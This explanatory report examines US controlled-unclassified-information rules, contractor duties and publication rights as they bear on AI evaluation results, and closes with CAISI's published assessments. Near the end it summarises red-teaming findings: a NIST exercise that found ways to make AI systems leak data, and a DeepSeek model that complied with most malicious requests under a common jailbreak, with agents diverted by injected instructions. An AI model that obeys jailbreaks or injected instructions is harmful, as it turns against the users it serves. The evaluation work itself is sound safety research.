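Guidance dated 2 September (ISOO, 2026) requires agencies to tell all authorised holders the outcome of a challenge. Otherwise one office could remove a marking while others continued to enforce it on their own copies.

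### How controls on a document end

When information no longer needs protection, agencies should decontrol it as soon as practicable. This can happen automatically on a set date or after a set event, such as the release of a software patch, if any authorised holder can verify the event. An agency can also decontrol a document when it decides to publish it, when the law behind the control changes, or when a holder asks.

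The regulation requires agencies to set a date or event for ending control only "where feasible". In its September guidance, ISOO omits that qualification and tells agencies to include a date or event with all CUI. If they comply, fewer markings will last indefinitely for lack of review. But there is still no maximum period, so an agency could choose a date decades away.

A leak does not decontrol a document. Staff must continue to protect it even if anyone can read it online, and an agency may not lift the controls afterwards to avoid accountability for the leak. Even proper decontrol does not authorise publication. The Federation of American Scientists identified this contradiction in the 2009 proposal, under which information could leave the control system and remain restricted in practice, and the final rules did not remove it.

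### How a whole category ends

Removing one document from control is usually easier than abolishing its category. Who can abolish a category depends on the authority behind it.

| Authority | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Sensitive Security Information; Protected Critical Infrastructure Information |
| Agency regulation | The agency, unless a statute requires the regulation | Commerce Department rules on exporting research |
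| Government-wide policy | The president or the office that issued it | The OMB memorandum behind the privacy category |
| Provisional approval | ISOO | Operations Security Information |

Sensitive Security Information covers details of transport security, such as airport screening procedures. Congress requires the Transportation Security Administration to restrict it, so the agency can revise its regulations but cannot abandon the category. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information covers the company reports that the Homeland Security Act exempts from FOIA. Companies can report weaknesses with more confidence because a new president cannot remove this protection by executive order. But a statutory category is also hard to correct if Congress drafts it too broadly.

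Many categories rest on more than one authority, so cancelling one may leave the others in force. Similarly, if a president revoked Executive Order 13556, agencies would lose their common rules and markings, but the statutes that require secrecy would still apply.

Ratcliffe asked the White House in 2020 to rescind the order, arguing that it had made markings more complicated instead of simpler. In June 2022 the National Security Council began a review that could have led to a revised or replacement order. The review had produced no new policy by late 2024, and the order remains in force.

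### How far agencies have retired the old labels

Agencies have been slow to carry out the order. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies. By the end of September 2024, almost fourteen years after Obama signed the order, 50% of them had completed a CUI policy, 45% were still working on one and 5% were not complying. The deadline had been December 2020. Only 41% had finished the required protections for their computer systems.

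The Commerce Department reported completing all three parts that ISOO tracks: policy, physical security and computer systems. The National Archives, which oversees the programme, did not expect to finish its own policy until January 2026, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a date of December 2029. ISOO attributed the delays partly to the pandemic and partly to the 2022 review, which led many agencies to wait for new rules.

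These figures come from the agencies themselves and measure policies, not the labels that staff use. An old label such as "For Official Use Only" has no force under the regulation, but it can remain on a stored document if the agency obtains a waiver. Staff must replace it when they reuse the information in a new document. Some new markings are also incomplete. In a February 2026 report, the DoD Inspector General noted that 4% of the documents examined from 2023, and 7% of those from 2024, lacked information in the block that should identify who controls them.

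In September 2026 ISOO cancelled the old deadlines, told agencies they should already have a working programme, and replaced its guidance on waivers. In a post on the change, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that waivers must fit one of three narrow types: for marking within the agency, for old material, or for urgent circumstances.

### Using AI to handle controlled information

ISOO (2026) published the most direct guidance on AI, ISOO Notice 2026-01, on 30 March. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems connected to the internet, or to other infrastructure outside the agency's control, without the required protections. An official who pasted a controlled test transcript into an ordinary public chatbot to get a summary would break this rule.

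The notice also describes systems that take in outside information but do not pass on what the user enters. ISOO considers this design better suited to protecting data but does not approve any particular product. It advises agencies to involve their technology, security and CUI staff in deciding which systems may hold controlled information.

AI also revives a concern raised in the 1984 directive on telecommunications security, that individually harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined. A model can search and compare thousands of documents far faster than a human analyst. The notice does not discuss this danger. Its closest passage acknowledges that agencies will want AI to "manage and manipulate organizational information at scale" and reminds them to follow the existing rules.

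The order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the test for classification. 32 CFR Part 2002, the regulation on controlled unclassified information (CUI), has no equivalent provision. An AI-written summary of harmless documents would be CUI only if a registered category covered the summary. A general rule for combinations would close this gap but could bring back the vagueness of the 1980s, since almost any large collection of facts might help an adversary.

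### Applying the test to an AI evaluation

As of June 2026, the latest entry in the registry's change log was from September 2022. No entry in the log, which began in 2017, adds a category for AI models or their evaluation. An evaluation report must therefore fit a category that officials designed for something else.

The closest category for software flaws is "Information Systems Vulnerability Information". The National Archives' *CUI Category* page defines it as information that could harm information systems if left unprotected. That wording is broad enough to include a flaw in commercial software, but the category rests on two provisions of the law on federal agencies' own information security. The case for control is therefore stronger when agencies use the flawed program than when only private customers do.

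Confidential business information is another possible category. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business secrets that they learn through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The Act could cover details of how a developer built its model. Whether it covers a score that the government produced in its own test is less clear.

Operations security might cover the government's testing methods. On its National Archives *CUI Category* page, this provisional category includes information that could indicate the government's "intentions, capabilities, operations, or activities". Read literally, this could include almost anything an agency does. A narrower reading would protect an account of which attacks the testers cannot detect, but not their conclusions about a private company's product. A separate category, written for the Department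 of Homeland Security, includes information about current or developing technology that, if released, could hinder that department's objectives or cause one of several other harms. It is probably a poor fit for a Commerce Department report.

Export controls may also cover some technical details, particularly those from chemical or biological tests. The first three possibilities are the most relevant to the invented report described at the start, in which a model completed 18 of 50 network-intrusion tasks.

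| Level of detail | Possible basis for control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Business information, if the developer has kept the model secret | Perhaps controlled until the developer announces the model |
| Verdict | None obvious | Not CUI |
| Scores | Business information, if the score reveals a trade secret | Doubtful, so probably not CUI |
| Method | Business information for the model's design; operations security for gaps in detection | Some passages may be CUI |
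| Materials | Vulnerability information for the two flaws and the transcript passages that reveal them | Those passages are probably CUI; most test tasks are not |

The unit created the report, so the whole document meets the first part of the CUI definition. The second part, the legal basis, applies to each passage separately. The order's rule on doubt weighs against marking the score, because 18 out of 50 reveals little about how the model works.

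The unit has a good reason to withhold the test tasks, because publishing them would spoil them for later tests. But wanting to reuse a test is not a legal basis for designating them CUI. The unit could leave the tasks unpublished, though it would need a FOIA exemption to refuse a request for them.

The system therefore gives the unit fairly good grounds to control the two flaws and weak grounds to control its overall finding. To control verdicts and scores as CUI, officials need a clearer legal basis than the current registry appears to provide.

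### Britain and the European Union

Britain gives its officials more discretion. In April 2014 the Cabinet Office adopted three classifications: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. It abolished CONFIDENTIAL and the two markings below it, RESTRICTED and PROTECT. OFFICIAL covers most government work, including routine business that an American agency would call unclassified.

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is an additional marking within that lowest level, for information that could cause more damage if it leaked. Officials apply it based on the likely harm, without needing a statute or a registered category. A British version of the invented report could therefore carry the marking throughout, although good practice would limit it to the passages that need protection.

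In Britain, as in the United States, the marking does not determine whether a requested record must be released. But the national security exemption in the British Freedom of Information Act, unlike the American one, can apply to information at any classification level, after officials weigh the public interest in release. A British official who wanted to withhold details of an unpatched flaw would therefore have a more direct argument than an American official would.

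The European Commission's 2015 security rules define "sensitive non-classified" information as material that the Commission must protect because of a legal obligation "and/or because of its sensitivity". The second ground resembles the agency discretion that Obama's order rejected. The EU's public access law still governs requests for such documents and has its own exceptions for public security and commercial interests.

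## When do these controls bind private companies?

The CUI regulation binds federal agencies. A company normally takes on CUI duties by signing a contract or other agreement with an agency, and those duties cover only information that the agency supplies or that the company creates or holds on the agency's behalf. For example, a manufacturer's drawings for a radio it designs for the Army may be CUI, but its drawings for a radio it developed with its own money and sells to hikers are not.

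Some of the laws behind CUI categories also apply to companies directly. Airlines, for example, must protect Sensitive Security Information under transport security regulations whether or not they have a federal contract. No comparable federal law restricts publishing AI test results in general, so a developer or evaluator that wants to publish must first check the agreements it has signed.

### The defence clauses

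The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has the most developed rules. Its main contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, is part of the department's supplement to the general federal purchasing regulation. The clause covers controlled technical information and other CUI that the department identifies in a contract and supplies to the contractor, or that the contractor collects or develops while doing the work.

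Contractors must protect this information by following NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for computers outside the government. Revision 2, which the department still enforces, has 110 requirements, including limiting who can log in, keeping records of what users do, and encrypting CUI that leaves the building. The contractor must write a plan that describes its systems and how it meets each requirement.

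A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it to the department within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can examine them. The clause covers potential as well as actual harm, so a company may have to report before it knows whether anyone took any information.

The clause also has a flow-down term, which requires the contractor to impose the same duties on any subcontractor that will handle the information. An AI testing company working for a larger defence contractor could therefore owe the same security duties without having signed anything with the government.

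These are mostly duties to guard information, but a separate clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, restricts publication. Where a contract includes it, the contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract without an official's written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from work that the parties agreed in advance was fundamental research. The official can refuse approval without identifying a CUI category or showing that release would be dangerous. The clause can therefore prevent publication of a whole evaluation even when the CUI rules would cover only a few passages.

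### Liability for false claims

A contractor that neglects its security duties can lose the contract. It may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. An invoice can count as false if the contractor knew it was breaking a requirement important enough to affect whether the government would pay.

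On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies went long periods without security plans, submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security, and stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring it met the required standard. The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach in its allegations. A testing company could face the same kind of claim over poorly protected CUI even if nothing leaked.

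### The suspended certification programme

Defence contractors have largely vouched for their own security. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, established in 2019, was meant to check those claims. Phase 1 relies on self-assessments, and Phase 2 would have introduced assessments by outside firms from 10 November 2026.

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026 and set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days. Government research had suggested that the policy would push many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The department cited an estimate from the Small Business Administration that outside certification would cost a small business $593,800. A company allowed to assess itself would pay about $388,600.

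On 3 September the department turned the pause into a binding instruction, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Contracting officers must remove the requirement for outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations, but self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain. The department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half favoured a pause and some reform. She argued that passing an assessment shows compliance at one moment and does not make a company secure.

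Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said that preparing for and passing an outside assessment would cost it just under $200,000, which is well below the government's estimate but a large sum for a firm that size.

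Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force had concluded that clearer CUI marking offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies facing these costs. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, other witnesses described securing entire packages of data because officials had not identified the small part that needed protection. But Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, said that removing the controlled details from an engineering drawing can make it useless to the supplier who works from it.

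Some subcontractors also still need certification despite the pause, because a company can require it from its suppliers even if the government does not. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which carries out these assessments and so has an interest in them, only 23.3% of the larger "prime" contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026)).

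### The proposed rule for civilian contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, has no specific requirements for CUI. Civilian agencies have either written their own contract terms for it or had none. This matters for AI evaluation because CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency.

On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the FAR, proposed a common rule as part of a larger rewrite of the regulation (Federal Register, 2026, Case 2026-001). The rule would apply to contracts that involve CUI, including many for commercial products and services, but not to purchases of off-the-shelf goods. It would carry over much of the defence system, including the requirements to report incidents within 72 hours and to pass the rules down to subcontractors.

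It would also require the newer Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, which groups the requirements into 17 families instead of 14 and adds some requirements, such as keeping a software inventory. A testing company working for both the Defense Department and a civilian agency would have to satisfy both versions as long as the defence clause refers to Revision 2.

The most useful change for contractors is a standard form, so far called only "SF XXX". The agency would have to complete it for each contract that involves CUI, stating what kind of CUI the contractor will handle, where it will be kept and who must mark it. Mondaq (2026) notes that contractors have long struggled to work out which information triggers their duties. If a contractor found information that seemed to lack a proper marking, it would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and treat the information as CUI until an official decided.

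An earlier, stricter version of the rule, from January 2025, gave contractors eight hours to report an incident and also covered suspected incidents. The FAR Council has dropped both provisions. It also deleted a proposed clause on reporting information that was only potentially CUI, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from Wiley, a law firm that advises contractors.

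The new version also narrows the definition of CUI. Cassidy, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*, list its exclusions:

- information in a contractor's own systems that did not come from a government agency;
- federally funded basic and applied research at specified academic institutions;
- information that a contractor creates or possesses, unless a law, regulation or government policy specifically requires the contractor to control it.

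The research exclusion, which resembles Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, depends on the type of institution. It would help a university team that tests AI models with federal money, but it would not obviously help a private testing company or non-profit doing the same work.

The last exclusion could matter more. Under the existing definition, information can be CUI if a law merely permits an agency to control it. Under the proposal, a contractor's own work would be CUI only if a law, regulation or policy required the contractor to control it. That would probably exclude many AI test results.

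Comments on the proposed CUI rule closed on 23 July. On 18 September the FAR Council proposed changes to other parts of the regulation, with comments due by 19 October. It had then issued eight of its twelve planned proposals. Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, found no date for the final rules in the September proposals. In early December the CUI rule still appeared to be only a proposal.

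### Executive Order 14438 and requests from Congress

Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, also restricts what contractors tell Congress. It relies on executive privilege, a constitutional doctrine that lets the president keep some communications confidential, rather than on the CUI rules. Democrats had won control of both chambers of Congress less than three weeks before the signing and were planning investigations.

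The order requires federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately notify the White House and their agency of any congressional request about their "communications or work with the executive branch", including requests already pending. They must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has deemed privileged. If they do not comply, agencies must consider ending their contracts or barring them from future ones.

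The order leaves important terms undefined. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) points out that "congressional request" could include an informal question from a single member. "Federal contractor" could include a large company that does only a small part of its business with the government, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). An AI developer that sells a chatbot service to one agency might therefore have to report a senator's letter about tests it had discussed with another agency.

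The duty to withhold is narrower and covers privileged communications. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026) notes that the order creates no blanket privilege over business records related to government work. An evaluator's memo advising officials on whether a model was safe to release might be privileged, but a table of scores is less likely to be.

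#### The reasons for the order and the objections to it

The order's main justification is that officials need to work with contractors on sensitive matters without worrying that confidential information will reach Congress. Otherwise, it says, agencies would share less with contractors, so government programmes would work less well. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* reported that the order also accuses congressional leaders of "harassing" companies and claims that uncoordinated responses force the executive branch into duplicate litigation.

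Part of this is conventional. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) notes that contractors already consulted agencies before answering Congress, and that courts generally require congressional investigations to have a valid legislative purpose. The practical argument is also somewhat persuasive, since a contractor may not know which of its emails with officials are privileged.

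Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026), she argued that contractors must choose between an existential risk to their business now and contempt proceedings later. She argued that whistleblower law would not solve the problem, because it protects people from reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress but does not stop an agency from ending a company's contract for answering an oversight request.

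Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful" (National Law Review (2026)). The legal objection is that Congress has its own constitutional power to investigate, and an executive order cannot cancel its subpoenas. A contractor that refuses to comply with a valid subpoena may face criminal contempt proceedings, even if it was following White House instructions.

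The order may also claim more privilege than the Justice Department has recognised. In August 2026 the department concluded that privilege can cover communications with the president's private advisers, but only if they are confidential, concern official presidential decisions, and involve or reflect contact with the president or the president's direct advisers. Most correspondence between a testing company and a Commerce Department official would probably not meet those conditions, though the government could argue for another form of executive privilege.

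The president's authority over contractors can also be challenged. The order relies partly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which presidents have long used to attach policies to contracts. Wiley (2024) wrote in *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* that courts were beginning to scrutinise that practice more closely. Several courts had blocked President Joe Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, which relied on the same Act.

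The order took effect immediately but is not self-executing, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), so agencies must tell contractors about their duties and require them to comply. The Office of Management and Budget must issue guidance but has no deadline. On 1 December, Arnold & Porter still described it as forthcoming. Nobody appears to have sued over the order by then, and the first real dispute may not come until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

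### Voluntary testing and non-disclosure agreements

A developer that lets CAISI test its model under a voluntary agreement is not selling the government anything, so the purchasing clauses do not apply. The agreement determines what the developer may publish. It might let either side publish, require both to consent, or give the developer time to check a draft for trade secrets. Signing is voluntary, but the confidentiality terms may bind a developer that signs.

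An agency cannot contract out of FOIA, so even if it has promised confidentiality in a non-disclosure agreement, it still needs an exemption to refuse a request for records.

Whether an agency can withhold a test result can depend on the legal form of its agreement with the company. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute governing these agreements protects trade secrets that the company supplies. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work from FOIA requesters for up to five years, if the results would have been confidential business information had they come from the company. If CAISI tested a model under such an agreement, it could have a firmer basis for withholding a score than the CUI categories provide, but it would still have to show that the score was commercially confidential.

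Outside evaluators that test models for developers also sign non-disclosure agreements. These are private contracts, and a developer can use one to stop an evaluator from publishing even when no government objects.

### Export controls

Export controls apply to companies whether or not they have an agreement with the government. The Commerce Department's rules cover civilian technology that also has military uses, while stricter State Department rules cover technology designed for weapons and military equipment.

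The Commerce Department's rules generally do not apply to unclassified technology that a company has made freely available to the public. So a developer might need a licence to send a technical file privately to a foreign evaluator, but not to post the same file on its website. The State Department, by contrast, maintains that companies need permission before they publish military technical data.

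For most AI evaluations, export rules restrict private sharing more than publication. A verdict or score would rarely contain enough technical detail to be controlled, but the transcript of a test involving a dangerous pathogen might. The Commerce Department's controls on hacking tools exempt reports of software vulnerabilities to those responsible for fixing them, so a tester can usually warn a foreign software maker about a flaw without a licence.

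### Promises to submit work for review

The government has sometimes enforced a right to read work before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without seeking it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and made him surrender his profits. The majority held that he had broken a duty of trust, and that the CIA needed a chance to check for harmful material before publication. Three justices dissented, partly because the government had not shown that he had revealed any secrets.

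*Snepp v. United States* (1980) strongly supports agencies when someone has signed a promise to submit material for review before publishing it, but it does not give them a general power to review what companies publish. Snepp had held a position of trust with access to secrets. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court added that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material under these agreements.

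Company engineers who receive security clearances to take part in classified tests sign non-disclosure agreements, and some must submit later writing for review. Those duties bind the engineers personally and don't cover what colleagues without clearances learned from the company's own unclassified tests.

### Court orders against publication

Without an agreement, the government would have to ask a court to block publication. Such an order is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

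*United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, is the best-known exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment someone produces it, even outside government, and allows the government to seek a court order against its release. The judge concluded that the article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that this danger outweighed the harm of delaying publication.

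The case is a weak precedent for AI evaluations. It ended before any higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional. The judge also relied on a statute written for nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI capabilities. To block an unclassified test result, the government would probably have to prove that publication would cause grave and immediate harm. It would have a stronger argument for blocking working instructions for attacking a power grid than for blocking a score of 18 out of 50.

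### Three versions of the same test

The right to publish the results of the invented network-intrusion test, including the score of 18 out of 50 and the two unpatched flaws, depends on who runs the test. The table gives the likely position if nobody involved used classified information.

| Who runs the test | Verdict and score | Method | The two flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator paid by the government | The agency may publish; the evaluator may need its permission | The same, except for the developer's trade secrets | The agency decides, and may have grounds to treat them as CUI |
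| A government unit, on a model lent by its developer | Either may publish, unless the agreement or a disclosure law prevents it | Either may publish its own part | The unit may control its copy; the developer must follow any terms it accepted |
| The developer itself | The developer may publish | The developer may publish | The developer may publish, but has good reason to wait for patches |

#### The paid evaluator

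The score is probably not CUI, but an evaluator working under a defence contract with the release clause would still need written approval even to announce that the model had completed 18 tasks.

Civilian contracts vary in whether they let a contractor publish its results. One long-standing FAR clause generally lets a contractor publish data it first produced under the contract. Another, for work the government wants to control, requires written permission. Two evaluators could therefore get the same result for two agencies, and only one might be free to publish it. An evaluator that wants to publish should settle its publication rights before it signs.

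The proposed FAR rule could also change how the flaws are treated. If only private customers used the flawed programs, the evaluator could argue that no law specifically required it to control what it had found. The agency could still use an ordinary contract term to forbid release.

If a congressional committee asked for the results of an AI evaluation done under a federal procurement contract, Executive Order 14438 would require the evaluator to tell the White House about the request. This requirement might not apply if the agency had paid through a grant. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that the order covers procurement contracts and does not expressly apply to grants or cooperative agreements.

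#### The developer that lends its model

When a government unit writes the evaluation report, the developer may receive a copy. The unit can publish its verdict and score unless the testing agreement or a law on business secrets prevents it. The developer can normally describe the result too, but if it accepted CUI terms with its copy, it must keep the controlled passages private.

A developer that sells its models to agencies may be a federal contractor under Executive Order 14438, but lending a model does not by itself make it one. If the developer is a contractor, a committee's request for its correspondence with the testing unit would probably concern "communications" with the executive branch, and the developer would have to report the request.

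The unit's report would not turn the developer's own records into CUI, even if they showed that the developer had noticed one of the two flaws before lending the model.

#### The developer that tests its own model

The developer's own result is not CUI, even if the company has unrelated government contracts. CAISI may have to protect any copy it receives from the developer as confidential business information, but the developer can still publish the original.

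Officials also cannot simply classify the result, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The developer would still have to comply with export controls, its agreements with outside testers, and any state or EU law that requires it to report certain results.

Officials could ask an AI developer not to publish a test result, and it might agree, especially if it hoped to win government contracts. Such a request has no legal force by itself. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties in order to suppress speech the government disfavours. The developer could cite that decision if it believed an agency had threatened its contracts to prevent publication, but it would have to prove that the request amounted to a threat.

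## What has the US government done with its own AI evaluation results?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, has published detailed results for a few models, most of them Chinese, and kept most of its other results private. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments. CAISI published two more in July. No written version of the instruction appears to be public, and officials do not seem to have cited a law or a category of controlled information to support it.

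### A report that NIST never released

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had already held back the results of an AI evaluation under the previous administration. In that evaluation, held in October 2024 at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, a few dozen researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave. Will Knight reported in WIRED in August 2025 that they found 139 new ways to do this, including getting the systems to leak personal data or produce misinformation. They also found weaknesses in a NIST standard meant to help companies run such tests.

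NIST finished its report on the exercise late in Joe Biden's presidency but did not publish it. Knight's unnamed sources said it was one of several AI documents that the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, NIST did not need a secrecy marking to keep the report private.

### What CAISI published before June 2026

In late 2024 the unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published two reports with its British counterpart on American models they had tested before release: a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later public reports on named models were mostly about Chinese ones.

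The first large evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It also tested how easily attackers could misuse the models. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

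CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists V4 Pro's scores beside those of three American models. The table compares V4 Pro with the best of the three on each test.

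| Benchmark | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 43.8% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 73.6% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.1% | 100% |

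V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics but scored about half as well on PortBench, the one benchmark in the table that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train their models on public tests, which may explain part of the difference. PortBench also measures a different skill, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from such training.

### The May 2026 agreements

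On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, and they support testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part.

NIST said in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of unreleased advanced models. CAISI had published reports on only a handful of named models. For the rest, the public does not know which models CAISI tested or how they scored. NIST did not explain in the announcement who decides whether to publish a result.

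The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI. Removing the announcement did not by itself end the agreements.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two related processes.

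The first is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the process and use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", while NIST is only consulted. The NSA decides which models pass the threshold, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

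The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders receive it. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, can then use the model before its general release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which the industry opposed. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

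CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that testing and access under the framework are subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. These requirements could protect a developer's trade secrets, but the order's wording leaves open whether they would also prevent either side from announcing a result.

The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities, so it provides no basis for classifying the result of a chemistry or biology test. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he understood the order to apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. If officials follow that reading, the order will not apply to most new models.

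### The instruction to stop publishing

Citing people familiar with the matter, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. The article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

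The article linked the halt to growing concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, but its sources did not call any particular report dangerous to publish. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. These officials were upset that the order seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group. OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

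White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross, but did not explain the halt. The evidence for the instruction is therefore second-hand, although members of Congress later wrote letters treating the reports as credible enough to require an answer.

Republican senator Ted Budd was among the first to write. In a letter of 26 June, posted by Senator Budd's office (2026), he supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", and pointed out that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

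### Two assessments in July

On 17 July CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI also tested Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark.

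CAISI disclosed four of the five levels of detail in this report: the test's existence, its verdict, its scores and much of its method. It specified the model version, hardware and settings it used. To check its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Its test materials were only partly public, since it kept private four of the eight benchmarks in the report that it had developed itself. It was more cautious about biology than about hacking. It said that its test of malicious cyber requests used 30 requests and listed the activities they covered, but for biology it described only "select sensitive biological queries", without saying how many.

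Six days later CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40% for its true success rate. The network had no active defenders, so even reliable success would not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

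The two institutes also asked models to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any code the attacker chose. The leading models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

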